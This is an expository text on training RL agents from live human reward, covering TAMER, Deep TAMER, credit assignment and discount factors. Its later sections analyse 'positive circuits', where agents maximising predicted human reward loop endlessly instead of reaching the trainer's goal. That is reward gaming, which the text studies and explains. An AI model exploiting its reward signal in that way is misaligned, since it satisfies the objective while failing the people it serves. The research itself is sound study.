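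Schiavi and colleagues compared directions with scalar feedback, in which the trainer marks each action as right or wrong. In the walking task, 350 to 500 directions were enough to guide learning, and scalar feedback needed almost ten times as many labels to do as well. In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 directions cut training steps by about a third, and scalar feedback needed five times as many labels for the same gain.

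The walking task shows why a direction is more informative than scalar feedback. The scalar trainer approved any heading within 20 degrees of the right one, so "wrong" still left 320 degrees of possible headings, while "clockwise" leaves about 180. Full demonstrations contain even more information. In the walking task, 50 to 100 of them were enough, but in billiards they did no better than directions.

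A program supplied the labels in all these comparisons. Boredom, encouragement and rewards given before an action did not distort them, so the results show how much information each type of label can carry when the trainer makes no mistakes. With real people, the advantage of directions could be larger, because "clockwise" is hard to use as encouragement, or smaller, because people confuse left and right, especially when a robot is facing them.

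In one final test, the researchers supplied the labels themselves. They gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, about one every five seconds, and the resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. This shows that the method is practical for experts, but not that untrained people would find it easy.

CueLearner can also adjust a robot that has already learned its task. When the researchers rotated the readings of the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 directions raised it to 82%. Directions did not help in a building with doorways and narrow corridors unlike those it had trained in. There, the robot sometimes needed to turn more than 60 degrees away from its chosen heading, but allowing such large corrections lowered its success rate from 68% to 61%.

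### What extra channels ask of the trainer

With a separate channel, the algorithm doesn't have to infer whether a signal is a judgement or a request, but the trainer has to choose the right channel and use it in time. Guidance can also mean more work for the trainer even when the agent needs fewer actions. In her expert test, Thomaz gave about 152 rewards per agent without guidance. With guidance, she gave about 93 rewards and up to 93 guidance clicks, so the total may have risen to as many as 185. At 1.5 seconds per pause, the 368 actions that the guided non-experts needed would also include about nine minutes of waiting.

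The designer also has to decide which objects or regions a trainer can click on and which actions each click allows. Suay's interface relied on a fixed camera, which he considered unsuitable for a robot that moves around. Directions such as "clockwise" work only when actions lie on a scale, like headings or forces. They would be useless to Sophie, whose actions, such as picking up the flour, don't lie on one.

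Even a suitable guidance channel does not make teaching easy. Most of the trainers in Senft and colleagues' experiment had one and still failed. Suay later asked 31 people, only six of whom called themselves robotics experts, to teach Nao to catch small moving toys. They had ten minutes to teach it with rewards and guidance, and they used both signals much as the algorithm assumed. Yet the best of them taught the robot the right action for only about 22% of its states.

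Suay and his colleagues could teach the task in the same ten minutes, so experience helped. Many participants saw no improvement until near the end, and some stopped giving rewards or changed how they gave them, hoping for a better response. The algorithm also learned slowly because it divided the camera's view into 100 cells and kept separate estimates for each. A reward for catching a toy in one cell did not directly change what the robot would do in the next.

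## Learning a model of the trainer's reward

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns a reward model, a function that predicts the human reward for a state and action. This avoids the separate estimates that slowed Suay's robot. If the model generalises well, it can make sensible predictions for situations the trainer has never judged.

A TAMER agent divides each reward among its recent actions, adjusts its model of the trainer's reward to fit, and then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

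### Fitting the model

Knox and Stone (*TAMER*, 2008) first tested the idea on Tetris, a game in which shapes made of four blocks fall one at a time and the player clears a row by filling it. Their agent chooses where each piece lands. It represents the board as 22 numbers, called features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them), and represents a placement by how much it would change each feature.

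The predicted human reward, Ĥ, is a weighted sum of those changes:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₂f₂₂

Here f₁ is the change in the first feature and w₁ is its weight, which the program has to learn. When the trainer sends a reward h, the program updates every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α · ( h − Ĥ(s, a) ) · fᵢ

The bracket contains the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, as in Q-learning.

Suppose all weights are 0, α is 0.01, and the agent places a piece that creates one hole. The trainer sends −1, and the weight for holes falls to −0.01. The agent now predicts a lower reward for creating a hole anywhere on the board, although the trainer has judged only one. The weights for column heights change too, because the piece also made some columns taller, and the agent needs further rewards to separate the two effects.

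In this version of TAMER, the program makes no update when the trainer sends nothing, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching. Silence therefore doesn't lower the estimate for a praised action, unlike in the earlier Q-learning example.

### Dividing a delayed reward

Tetris pieces fell slowly enough for the program to credit each reward to the previous placement. But when an agent acts several times a second, the trainer cannot respond to each action before the next one begins. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) therefore treats the trainer's delay as random. It assumes that each reward refers to a single action and credits each recent action with the probability that the reward refers to it.

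For example, suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. A step's credit is then the length of its overlap with that 0.25-second range, divided by 0.25.

| Time before the key press | Overlap with the range | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 s | 0 s | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 s | 0.05 s | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 s | 0.1 s | 0.4 |

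The latest step gets no credit because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet, and steps more than 0.4 seconds old get none either.

The program then makes one update for all the steps together. With cₜ as the credit for step t, and fₜ as its features, the update is:

error = h − Σ cₜ · Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ)

w ← w + α · error · Σ cₜ · fₜ

The symbol Σ means a sum over the recent steps. If α is 0.1 and the four steps involve four different state-action pairs, each with its own weight starting at 0, a reward of +1 raises the weights by 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04.

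If the trainer meant the step that began 0.3 seconds before the key press, 60% of the credit went to the wrong steps. Such errors should shrink over many rewards, because the action the trainer likes receives credit each time while the actions around it vary. The errors will persist if the same actions always occur together.

In a later version, described by Knox and Stone in their work on discounting, each step's training label is the sum of its shares of all rewards. The four steps above would get labels of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Pressing the key three times in quick succession would roughly triple these labels, so a trainer with only two keys can still express stronger approval.

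### Why the highest prediction amounts to γ = 0

To act, the agent predicts the reward for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It ignores any rewards that might follow, which makes it a myopic learner. With γ = 0, the Q-learning update loses its term for future reward and becomes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r − Q(s, a) )

This rule moves Q towards the average reward for that state and action, which the reward model also estimates. An action's value and its predicted immediate reward are therefore the same quantity. Knox and Stone also published steps for turning Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, into TAMER, and the first step is to set γ to 0.

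They justify this by assuming that trainers have already considered an action's long-term effects when they judge it. Their example task, mountain car, shows why this might work. A car sits in a valley between two hills and has to build up momentum by driving back and forth to reach the top of one. With a programmed reward of −1 per step, an agent has to experience whole attempts to discover that driving away from the goal can help. A trainer who understands the task can reward the car as soon as it reverses.

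TAMER agents usually need no random exploration. If the agent predicts 0.3 for accelerating left and 0.1 for accelerating right, it will keep accelerating left until punishment pushes that prediction below 0.1, then try accelerating right. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about the best action, because the trainer has no reason to punish the alternatives.

### Tetris and mountain car results

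Nine people trained Tetris agents, five of them experienced in AI and four with no background in computer science. After practising, they trained for about 15 minutes. Their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with results that other researchers had published for agents learning without a trainer:

| Method | Lines at game 3 | Peak average | Games to reach peak |
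|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the others, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspect that TAMER's learning algorithm caused its low peak. The fixed learning rate may have kept it from settling on good weights, and a weighted sum of 22 features may be too simple to describe a person's rewards, even though it can describe an excellent Tetris strategy.

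Knox and Stone's mountain car experiment tested the method for dividing credit, because the car acted about every 150 milliseconds. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes. Knox and Stone treated each person's first agent as practice and compared the other two with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned to do well over three episodes and the other over 20.

On average, TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the three-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and then performed about as well. Agents trained by the five best trainers beat both versions, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

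These comparisons count only the agent's experience. AI students and postdocs were told to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route, so some of the learning took place before the agent's first episode. This is reasonable if the aim is to pass on what a person knows, but it makes 20 episodes a poor measure of total effort.

Knox and Stone concluded that agents learn fastest from human reward but reach the highest final performance with programmed reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes later methods that combine both kinds of reward, including TAMER+RL and DQN-TAMER.

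### Deep TAMER and image input

A linear reward model depends on someone choosing useful features, such as the number of holes in Tetris. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network that takes images as input. The paper tested this network on the Atari game Bowling, where the agent saw the two latest screens, a total of 51,200 pixel values.

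Fifteen minutes of human reward is too little to train a large network from scratch. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network beforehand, without a human trainer, on screens from random play. This part learned to compress each screen into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct it. During the session, the trainer's rewards adjusted only the small remaining part, which predicts human reward from those 100 numbers.

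The program also stored every reward with the actions it might refer to, and every ten time steps it trained on a random sample from this store. Trainers sent a reward only about once every 25 steps, so most updates came from old feedback.

Finally, Warnell and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimises. The 2009 version of TAMER reduces the squared error of the combined prediction, while Deep TAMER reduces a separate error for each action, weighted by its credit c:

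TAMER: ( h − Σ cₜ · Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ) )²

Deep TAMER: c · ( Ĥ(s, a) − h )²

In the example with 0.1-second steps, suppose the three steps with credits of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 have predictions of 0, 1 and 1.5. The combined prediction is 0 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so TAMER makes no change after a reward of +1. Deep TAMER would raise the first prediction and lower the third, because it moves each one towards 1.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. The agents passed the trainers' average score after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six agents beat their own trainers, and the other three matched them. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score made no progress in the same time, and in earlier tests they still played badly after at least 50 million steps.

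Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, and the agents failed to learn a useful policy. This shows that a linear model of raw pixels is inadequate for Bowling, but not how much each of Deep TAMER's changes contributed. Bowling also suits the method because only a few decisions matter in each throw, and the trainer soon sees how many pins fell.

Trainers did wait to see this, so their rewards usually came two to four seconds after the decisions that mattered. Warnell and colleagues spread credit evenly over actions from about 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, which placed about half of it in the two-to-four-second period. Agents learned less well with a distribution suggested in the original TAMER work, which assumes faster reactions and puts only about 1% of the credit on actions more than two seconds old. The right delay therefore depends on what trainers are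 waiting to see, as well as on how quickly they can press a key.

### What the design assumes about trainers

TAMER assumes that a reward refers to recent behaviour. Players in Sophie's Kitchen often broke this assumption by rewarding actions in advance. Knox and Stone discouraged this by telling Tetris trainers to wait until a move was complete, and mountain car trainers not to reward an action they anticipated. The good results therefore came from trainers they had asked to behave as the algorithm assumes.

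The design also assumes that the state and action are enough to predict the reward. This assumption can fail when the trainer and the agent have different information. When Knox and colleagues trained the robot Nexi to move in relation to an object, cameras tracked the object's position. If it moved out of range, the robot kept using the object's last recorded position, while Knox judged the robot's behaviour by where the object really was. This mismatch was the most common cause of failed sessions until the researchers added an alarm.

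A trainer's standards may also change during a session. If someone rewards a clumsy move ten times early on and punishes it ten times later, a model that weights all the labels equally will predict a reward of 0, even though the trainer now dislikes the move. Knox and Stone wanted recent labels to count for more because they expected standards to rise in this way, though they had not tested this.

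TAMER's gradual updates favor recent labels, but only weakly at the learning rates used. If a model keeps a separate weight for each state-action pair, an α of 0.01 reduces a label's influence by 1% with each later label for the same pair. After 100 more labels, the old one still has 37% of its original influence. Deep TAMER weakens this preference further because it stores every label and can keep training on one from the first minute until the session ends.

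### Reward models trained on live feedback since 2024

More recent tests have been less favourable to Deep TAMER. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 untrained people use a strengthened version of it. This version performed about as well as the paper's method on Bowling but far worse on two harder games, although the paper's method also used the games' own rewards.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used the feedback from those 50 people to study what happens when a reward model takes over after the trainer leaves. The trainers had rated the agent continuously for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different ratings at different times, so a model trained to predict the ratings directly learns from contradictory data.

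They therefore converted the ratings into comparisons. Within each five-second window, which contains ten ratings, their program compares all 45 pairs and records which behaviour the trainer rated higher. It counts a difference of less than 5% of the rating scale as a tie. The reward model learns to predict the result of each comparison. This assumes that a trainer's standards hardly change in five seconds.

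With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, this method beat direct prediction in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one of them. A version that combined votes from 50 separate reward models did best overall, and in the two harder games it beat rewards designed by experts. But someone training a household robot would not usually have feedback from 49 other people to combine with their own.

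In much current work on reward models, no one watches the agent learn. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rate recorded clips, and an agent later trains on the resulting reward model. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) covers systems that learn from demonstrations, from videos of robots and people, and from scores that GPT-4o assigned to robot videos. Rating recorded clips removes the problem of reaction time, but the trainer can no longer correct the agent as it learns.

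### What a myopic learner gains and loses

Setting γ to 0 turns the problem into supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. The designer can use any standard supervised method and choose between models with well-tested techniques. When Knox and colleagues trained the robot Nexi, they predicted each reward from the most similar situations in which it had taken the same action. Knox used this one algorithm to teach Nexi five behaviours, including approaching the object, turning away from it, and keeping the distance two people would keep in conversation. The first took 27 minutes of active training, and each of the others took less than ten.

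The disadvantage is that the trainer has to teach every step. Suppose a trainer gives 0 for the move that reaches a goal and −1 for every other move. An agent with γ = 1 could work out the shortest route from these rewards, because a shorter route collects fewer penalties. A myopic learner would predict −1 for every move except the last, so it would have no reason to prefer one direction over another until it was next to the goal.

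The trainer must instead judge each move along the way, which Knox and Stone call being forced to "micromanage" the agent. This is manageable on a grid of 30 cells but gets harder as the task grows, and the trainer has to know which moves are good. With a higher γ, a trainer could in principle reward the agent for reaching the goal and leave it to find the route, so Knox and Stone then tested how agents behave when they add up human rewards over time.

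## Why maximising a trainer's total reward can fail

Agents built to maximise total human reward over time often avoided the goal their trainers were teaching them to reach. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), attributed this to positive circuits, which are repeatable loops of behaviour that earn more reward than punishment. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can earn no more reward, so an agent that values future reward highly may earn more by repeating the loop forever. The robot in the earlier example, which kept stepping towards its trainer and back again, was in such a circuit.

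### Trainers' bias towards praise

Positive circuits are more likely when trainers praise more than they punish. In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of rewards were positive. Knox and Stone found a similar pattern in the records of two earlier TAMER experiments, one with 27 Tetris trainers and one with 19 mountain car trainers. Of these 46 people, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts.

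Good performance cannot explain all of this praise. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines a game, and many of those agents averaged less than one. All eight trainers still gave more positive reward than negative.

The agents may have raised the share of praise, though, because a TAMER agent repeats whatever it expects its trainer to reward. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) avoided this in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* by asking 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed clear failures. On average, people still gave 1.71 times as much positive feedback as negative when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 times as much when it had a face designed to look cute. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061), and individuals varied a lot. A failed attempt can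 also include good moves, so praise during one isn't always a mistake.

### A loop that beats the goal

Suppose a task consists of two squares, S1 and S2, with a goal beyond them. Each step forward earns 1, including the step into the goal. A step back earns 0, and reaching the goal ends the episode. From S2, finishing is worth 1. The agent could instead step back to S1, return to S2 and repeat this forever, which is worth:

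0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

Looping is worth more than finishing once γ exceeds about 0.62. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 4.74.

As in the earlier example, the trainer can fix this by punishing the backward step. If that step earns −p, looping is worth (γ − p)/(1 − γ²), and at γ = 0.9 the agent prefers the goal once p exceeds 0.71. At γ = 0.99, p has to exceed 0.97. The closer γ is to 1, the closer the punishment for retreating must be in size to the reward for advancing. People who lean towards praise are unlikely to punish retreats that heavily every time.

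A bigger reward for reaching the goal also works if γ is below 1. The reward would have to exceed 4.74 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. In the second case, the trainer would have to press the positive key about 50 times for a single move. At γ = 1 the loop's value is infinite, so no finite reward is large enough.

Knox and Stone's solution was to make the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. If the step into the goal returns the agent to S1, an agent that always moves forward earns 1 at every step. At γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, about twice as much as looping earns.

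The table gives the value of each choice from S2 at γ = 0.9. In the last row, the trainer adds 0.5 to every reward.

| Step forward | Step back | Finishing, if the goal ends the episode | Finishing, if the goal leads back to S1 | Looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 4.74 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 9.74 |

The extra praise adds 5 to the value of looping. In the continuing task it also adds 5 to the value of finishing, so the agent's preference stays the same. In the episodic task it adds only 0.5 to the value of finishing, because the agent takes just one more step before the rewards stop. A general bias towards praise therefore does no harm to an agent that acts optimally in a continuing task, but in an episodic task it can make the agent loop instead of finishing.

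### The same problem in reward shaping

Designers of programmed rewards had run into such loops before. In reward shaping, a designer adds rewards to a task's reward function to help the agent learn faster. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

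Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus its distance from the goal. When the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′, the extra reward is:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F never changes which policy is best, because the intermediate potentials cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) disappear. If the potential at the goal is 0, the whole path adds −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Klassen (2016) states the same result in terms of action values in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of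 actions in that state does not change.

Ng and his colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

In the two-square example, let Φ be −2 at S1, −1 at S2 and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives 1.1 for stepping from S1 to S2, 1 for stepping into the goal and −0.8 for stepping back. Looping forever from S2 then earns a total discounted reward of (−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1)/(1 − 0.81) = 1, the same as finishing.

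The formula removes the loop's advantage without giving the goal one. In ordinary shaping this doesn't matter, because the task's own reward, such as −1 per step, makes finishing better. When human reward is the only reward, a trainer who followed the formula perfectly would give a reward-maximising agent no reason to prefer the goal. To create that preference, the trainer would have to punish retreats a little more than the formula requires. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why human rewards create loops than as a guide for trainers.

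Similar loops still arise in learning systems. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that an agent given a positive reward whenever it matches an expert's action can collect more reward by alternating between matching and non-matching actions than by finishing the task. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that a reward for progress in gathering evidence towards an answer adds up to zero on every closed loop only if it is a difference of potentials. Rewarding the agent at each step for its total progress so far does not meet this condition, and an agent that gathers all its evidence immediately and then never answers can outscore one that works steadily towards an answer.

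### Human reward at different discount factors

Knox and Stone first looked for positive circuits without a live trainer. They took a reward model from each of the 19 mountain car trainers and let agents learn from its predictions for 4,000 episodes, at 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. An episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 episodes, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was meeting its learning objective even as it failed at the task. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each was repeating a circuit. Agents at this setting typically did well for a while before their performance quickly collapsed, presumably once they had found a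 circuit that kept earning predicted reward.

However, these trainers had taught agents with γ = 0 and had never seen the looping that their rewards could cause. A trainer who saw a car rolling back and forth might well have started to punish it. Knox and Stone therefore needed trainers who could respond to an agent while it used a higher γ.

For this they wrote VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's reward model with value iteration, a standard way to calculate the value of every state when the program already knows where each action leads. In the 30-cell grid, the program updates each cell s with:

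V(s) ← max ( Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) )

Here Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted human reward, as in TAMER, and the maximum is over the four possible moves. The program updates all 30 cells every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per move. The robot then takes the action with the highest value in the bracket. With γ = 0, it behaves like a TAMER agent.

This much calculation keeps the robot close to the best policy for its current reward model, lagging by a few moves at most. If the robot performs badly, the likely cause is therefore the objective it is maximising rather than slow learning.

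Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, randomly assigned each to one of five values of γ, and kept the data from 42 of them. Each session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves. Success fell as γ rose, and significantly fewer robots reached the goal five times at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) than at γ = 0. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, but with only seven to ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

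After each session, Knox and Stone searched the trainer's reward model for loops that earned a positive total. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. Under any of those 35, an agent that maximised its return at γ = 1 would never reach the goal. Many of the robots still succeeded, because a loop that an agent would repeat forever at γ = 1 may be worth little at a lower γ.

The trainers did adapt their feedback. All ten at γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most of those at γ = 0.99 or γ = 1 gave mostly negative reward. One person in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot responded little to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Others may have punished the robot simply because it behaved worse, without working out why it did.

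Even among the trainers who gave mainly negative reward, half created a positive circuit, because a single loop with too little punishment is enough to create one. The seven trainers who created none all gave less than 0.63 units of positive reward per unit of negative reward. At each γ, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher proportion of positive reward than those that did, which is the opposite of what a trainer would expect.

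### Removing or reversing praise

A designer could rule out positive circuits by making every human reward negative. The robot would then head for the goal to escape further punishment. Knox and Stone rejected this because it treats every ending of an episode as a success, so the trainer could no longer teach the robot that some endings, such as a crash, are failures. Poole and Lee also object that people use positive and negative feedback in different ways, so discarding the positive half could make complicated tasks harder to learn. They add that this needs more research.

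Eggers and colleagues tried reversing some of the praise instead. Their version of TAMER compares the trainer's feedback with a programmed reward. If the trainer praises too many bad actions, the program starts randomly turning positive feedback negative, and does so more often if the trainer doesn't improve. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, this version earned higher returns than ordinary TAMER, though it still hadn't reached a positive return after ten episodes. The test was very small, and the method needs a programmed reward that already distinguishes good actions from bad ones, which may make the trainer's praise unnecessary.

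### Making the task continue

Sending the robot back to the start when it reaches the goal does not change the trainer's rewards. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this reset and analysed data from 107 people. This time the robots did about equally well at every γ below 1, and the γ = 0.99 group had the highest rate of full success. As far as Knox and Stone knew, nobody had previously trained an agent successfully from live human reward with such a high γ and such long time steps.

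At γ of 0.9 or below, the more successful robots had received a higher proportion of positive reward, as expected if trainers praise good behaviour. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, the trend was in the same direction but not significant.

Comparing the two experiments directly is riskier than comparing groups within each one, because the second experiment's trainers may have been less able. Making the task continuing cannot affect a myopic learner (γ = 0), yet fewer robots in the γ = 0 group succeeded in the second experiment than in the first, though the difference was not significant. The stronger evidence is that success fell as γ rose among randomly assigned trainers in the first experiment, but showed no such decline below γ = 1 in the second.

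Since all values of γ below 1 worked about equally well, Knox and Stone looked for some other benefit of valuing future reward. They gave two further tests, without a trainer, to the robots that had learned to reach the goal five times within 300 moves. In the first, each robot started from ten cells that were not on the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful robots reached the goal from all ten cells, each time in under 100 moves. Robots trained at lower values of γ did so less often.

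In the second test, Knox and Stone blocked the usual route two cells before the goal. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way round. Only one of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, and none did at γ below 0.9.

A robot with γ = 0 has little to guide it in an unfamiliar cell, where its reward model may predict about the same reward for every move. With γ = 0.99, value spreads outwards from the moves the trainer praised, so the robot can move towards them. Knox and Stone conclude that these robots had learned something about the goal as well as the steps to it. The tests only partly support this, because a robot that had learned only the value of the praised route would also head back to it from an unfamiliar cell, and might rejoin it beyond an obstacle. Robots trained at different values of γ may also have visited different numbers of the test cells during training.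 The result is still useful in practice, because the trainer did not have to teach every detour.

Making a task continuing works less well when the agent waits a long time between successes. In the two-square example, suppose getting from the goal back to S1 takes three steps that earn no reward. At γ = 0.9, going to the goal is then worth 4.04, which is again less than the 4.74 from looping.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a more extreme case. Their agent has to pass through an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1, to collect a large reward. It then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If a learned reward function gives the intermediate state even a little credit for leading to the large reward, the agent can maximise the learned reward by staying there forever. Its true reward is then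 −1 at every step, the worst average possible.

They argue that common methods create this error because people's choices depend on what they expect to happen later as well as on what they want for its own sake. Their mathematics covers choices between two stretches of behaviour, but a similar problem arises with live rewards. If trainers already allow for an action's long-term effects, as TAMER's designers assumed, an algorithm with a high γ counts those effects twice.

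### When the agent updates only nearby values

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every cell because the grid has only 30. Large tasks have far too many states for this, so most algorithms, including Q-learning, mainly update the states that the agent visits or could soon reach. To test whether making the task continuing would still solve the problem with such limited updates, Knox and Stone wrote a second version, aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates routes of up to 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updates only the values along them.

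They compared the two programs at γ = 0.99 with new trainers. In the continuing task, the median robot first reached the goal after 70 moves with VI-TAMER and after 250 with aVI-TAMER. Far fewer aVI-TAMER robots reached the goal ten times.

The second program also made fewer updates per move, typically 589 compared with 4,800, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the gap. Each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of possible routes by four, so four times as many updates would let the program examine every route less than one move further ahead.

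They suspect that the trainer's praise is the cause. Every cell starts with a value of 0. Once the trainer has praised a few moves, the cells around the robot have positive values, while cells the program has never updated remain at 0. Suppose the robot finds a nearby loop that earns an average of 0.5 per move. At γ = 0.99, that loop is worth about 50, while an unexplored corridor leading to the goal still has a value of 0. The robot stays in the loop, so the program keeps updating the same cells and the trainer never gets to praise the moves near the goal.

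Giving unexplored cells high initial values would draw the robot towards them, so it would have to try a great many bad moves while its trainer watched and would seem to be ignoring the feedback. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the average reward instead, but they did not test this. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that starting a learner's action values at a state's potential leads to the same updates as adding potential-based shaping rewards. This suggests that their change could affect where an agent explores without changing which policy is best.

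With local updates, making the task continuing no longer clearly improved overall success, but it may have made success more stable. Among robots that completed a perfect run early on, four of 11 later went back to a slower route in the continuing task, compared with seven of nine in the episodic task. With so few robots, the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone suggest that trainers praise more once the robot gets everything right, and that in an episodic task this extra praise can make loops more attractive.

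The mountain car models gave clearer results. When Knox and Stone made that task continuing, again with an algorithm that updates mainly nearby states, performance improved at every γ from 0.3 upwards. At γ = 0.99, the car took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode. But a high γ was still not a good choice. Performance was especially poor above 0.9, and even the best γ, 0.7, was not significantly better than 0.

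### Adding a way to fail

In the original grid, a trainer could overcome positive circuits by punishing everything. This odd but simple strategy could work because the robot could stop the punishment only by reaching the goal. Many real tasks have quicker ways to end, such as crashing a car on the way to a destination.

Knox and Stone therefore added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. Suppose the trainer gives −1 for every move, γ is 0.99 and the pit is eight moves away. Wandering forever is then worth −100, taking the 19-move route to the goal about −17, and falling into the pit about −8. In the episodic task, a robot that maximises its return would always choose the pit. In the continuing version, both the pit and the goal led back to the start, so reaching either one did not end the penalties.

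Each trainer taught one of the two programs in one of the two versions of the task, with about 15 people in each of the four groups. VI-TAMER did significantly better in the continuing task than in the episodic one on every measure, including how many robots reached the goal ten times (p < 0.0001). It also did better than aVI-TAMER in the continuing task, but this difference was significant at the 5% level only for how soon the robot first reached the goal.

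In the episodic task, the order reversed, and more robots reached the goal ten times with aVI-TAMER than with VI-TAMER (p = 0.04), even though aVI-TAMER was worse at maximising reward. Knox and Stone suspect that it was also worse at finding positive circuits. If so, a more powerful algorithm can do worse at the trainer's task when its learning objective doesn't match that task.

The researchers had expected the pit to widen the gap between the continuing and episodic versions, but with aVI-TAMER the two still performed about equally well. The pit may have helped the robot as well as endangering it. A robot that went there explored new cells on the way and gave its trainer a chance to reward moves in that part of the grid. Some of those moves may have led it towards the goal.

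For practical systems, Knox and Stone recommend a myopic learner, because large tasks make local updates hard to avoid. They recommend high discount factors only for research, preferably in continuing tasks. They consider this research worthwhile because an agent that could learn a goal from human reward might eventually find better ways to reach it than its trainer knows.

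## Rewards as messages about the right action

A positive circuit is a serious mistake if the trainer means rewards as incentives, but it is no mistake if each reward is only a comment on the latest move. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used this difference in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* to find out how trainers intend their rewards.

### Incentives or comments

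Suppose parents give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet. Under the incentive hypothesis, they expect him to learn that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. Under the communication hypothesis, they expect him to infer from the candy that using the toilet is the right thing to do.

In both cases he uses the toilet again, so we cannot tell from a single action which hypothesis is true. The hypotheses predict different behavior when a task has several steps and the learner can go back. Ho and colleagues designed such a task, in which a virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine tiles and has to reach a house in the top right corner. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must stay out of. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

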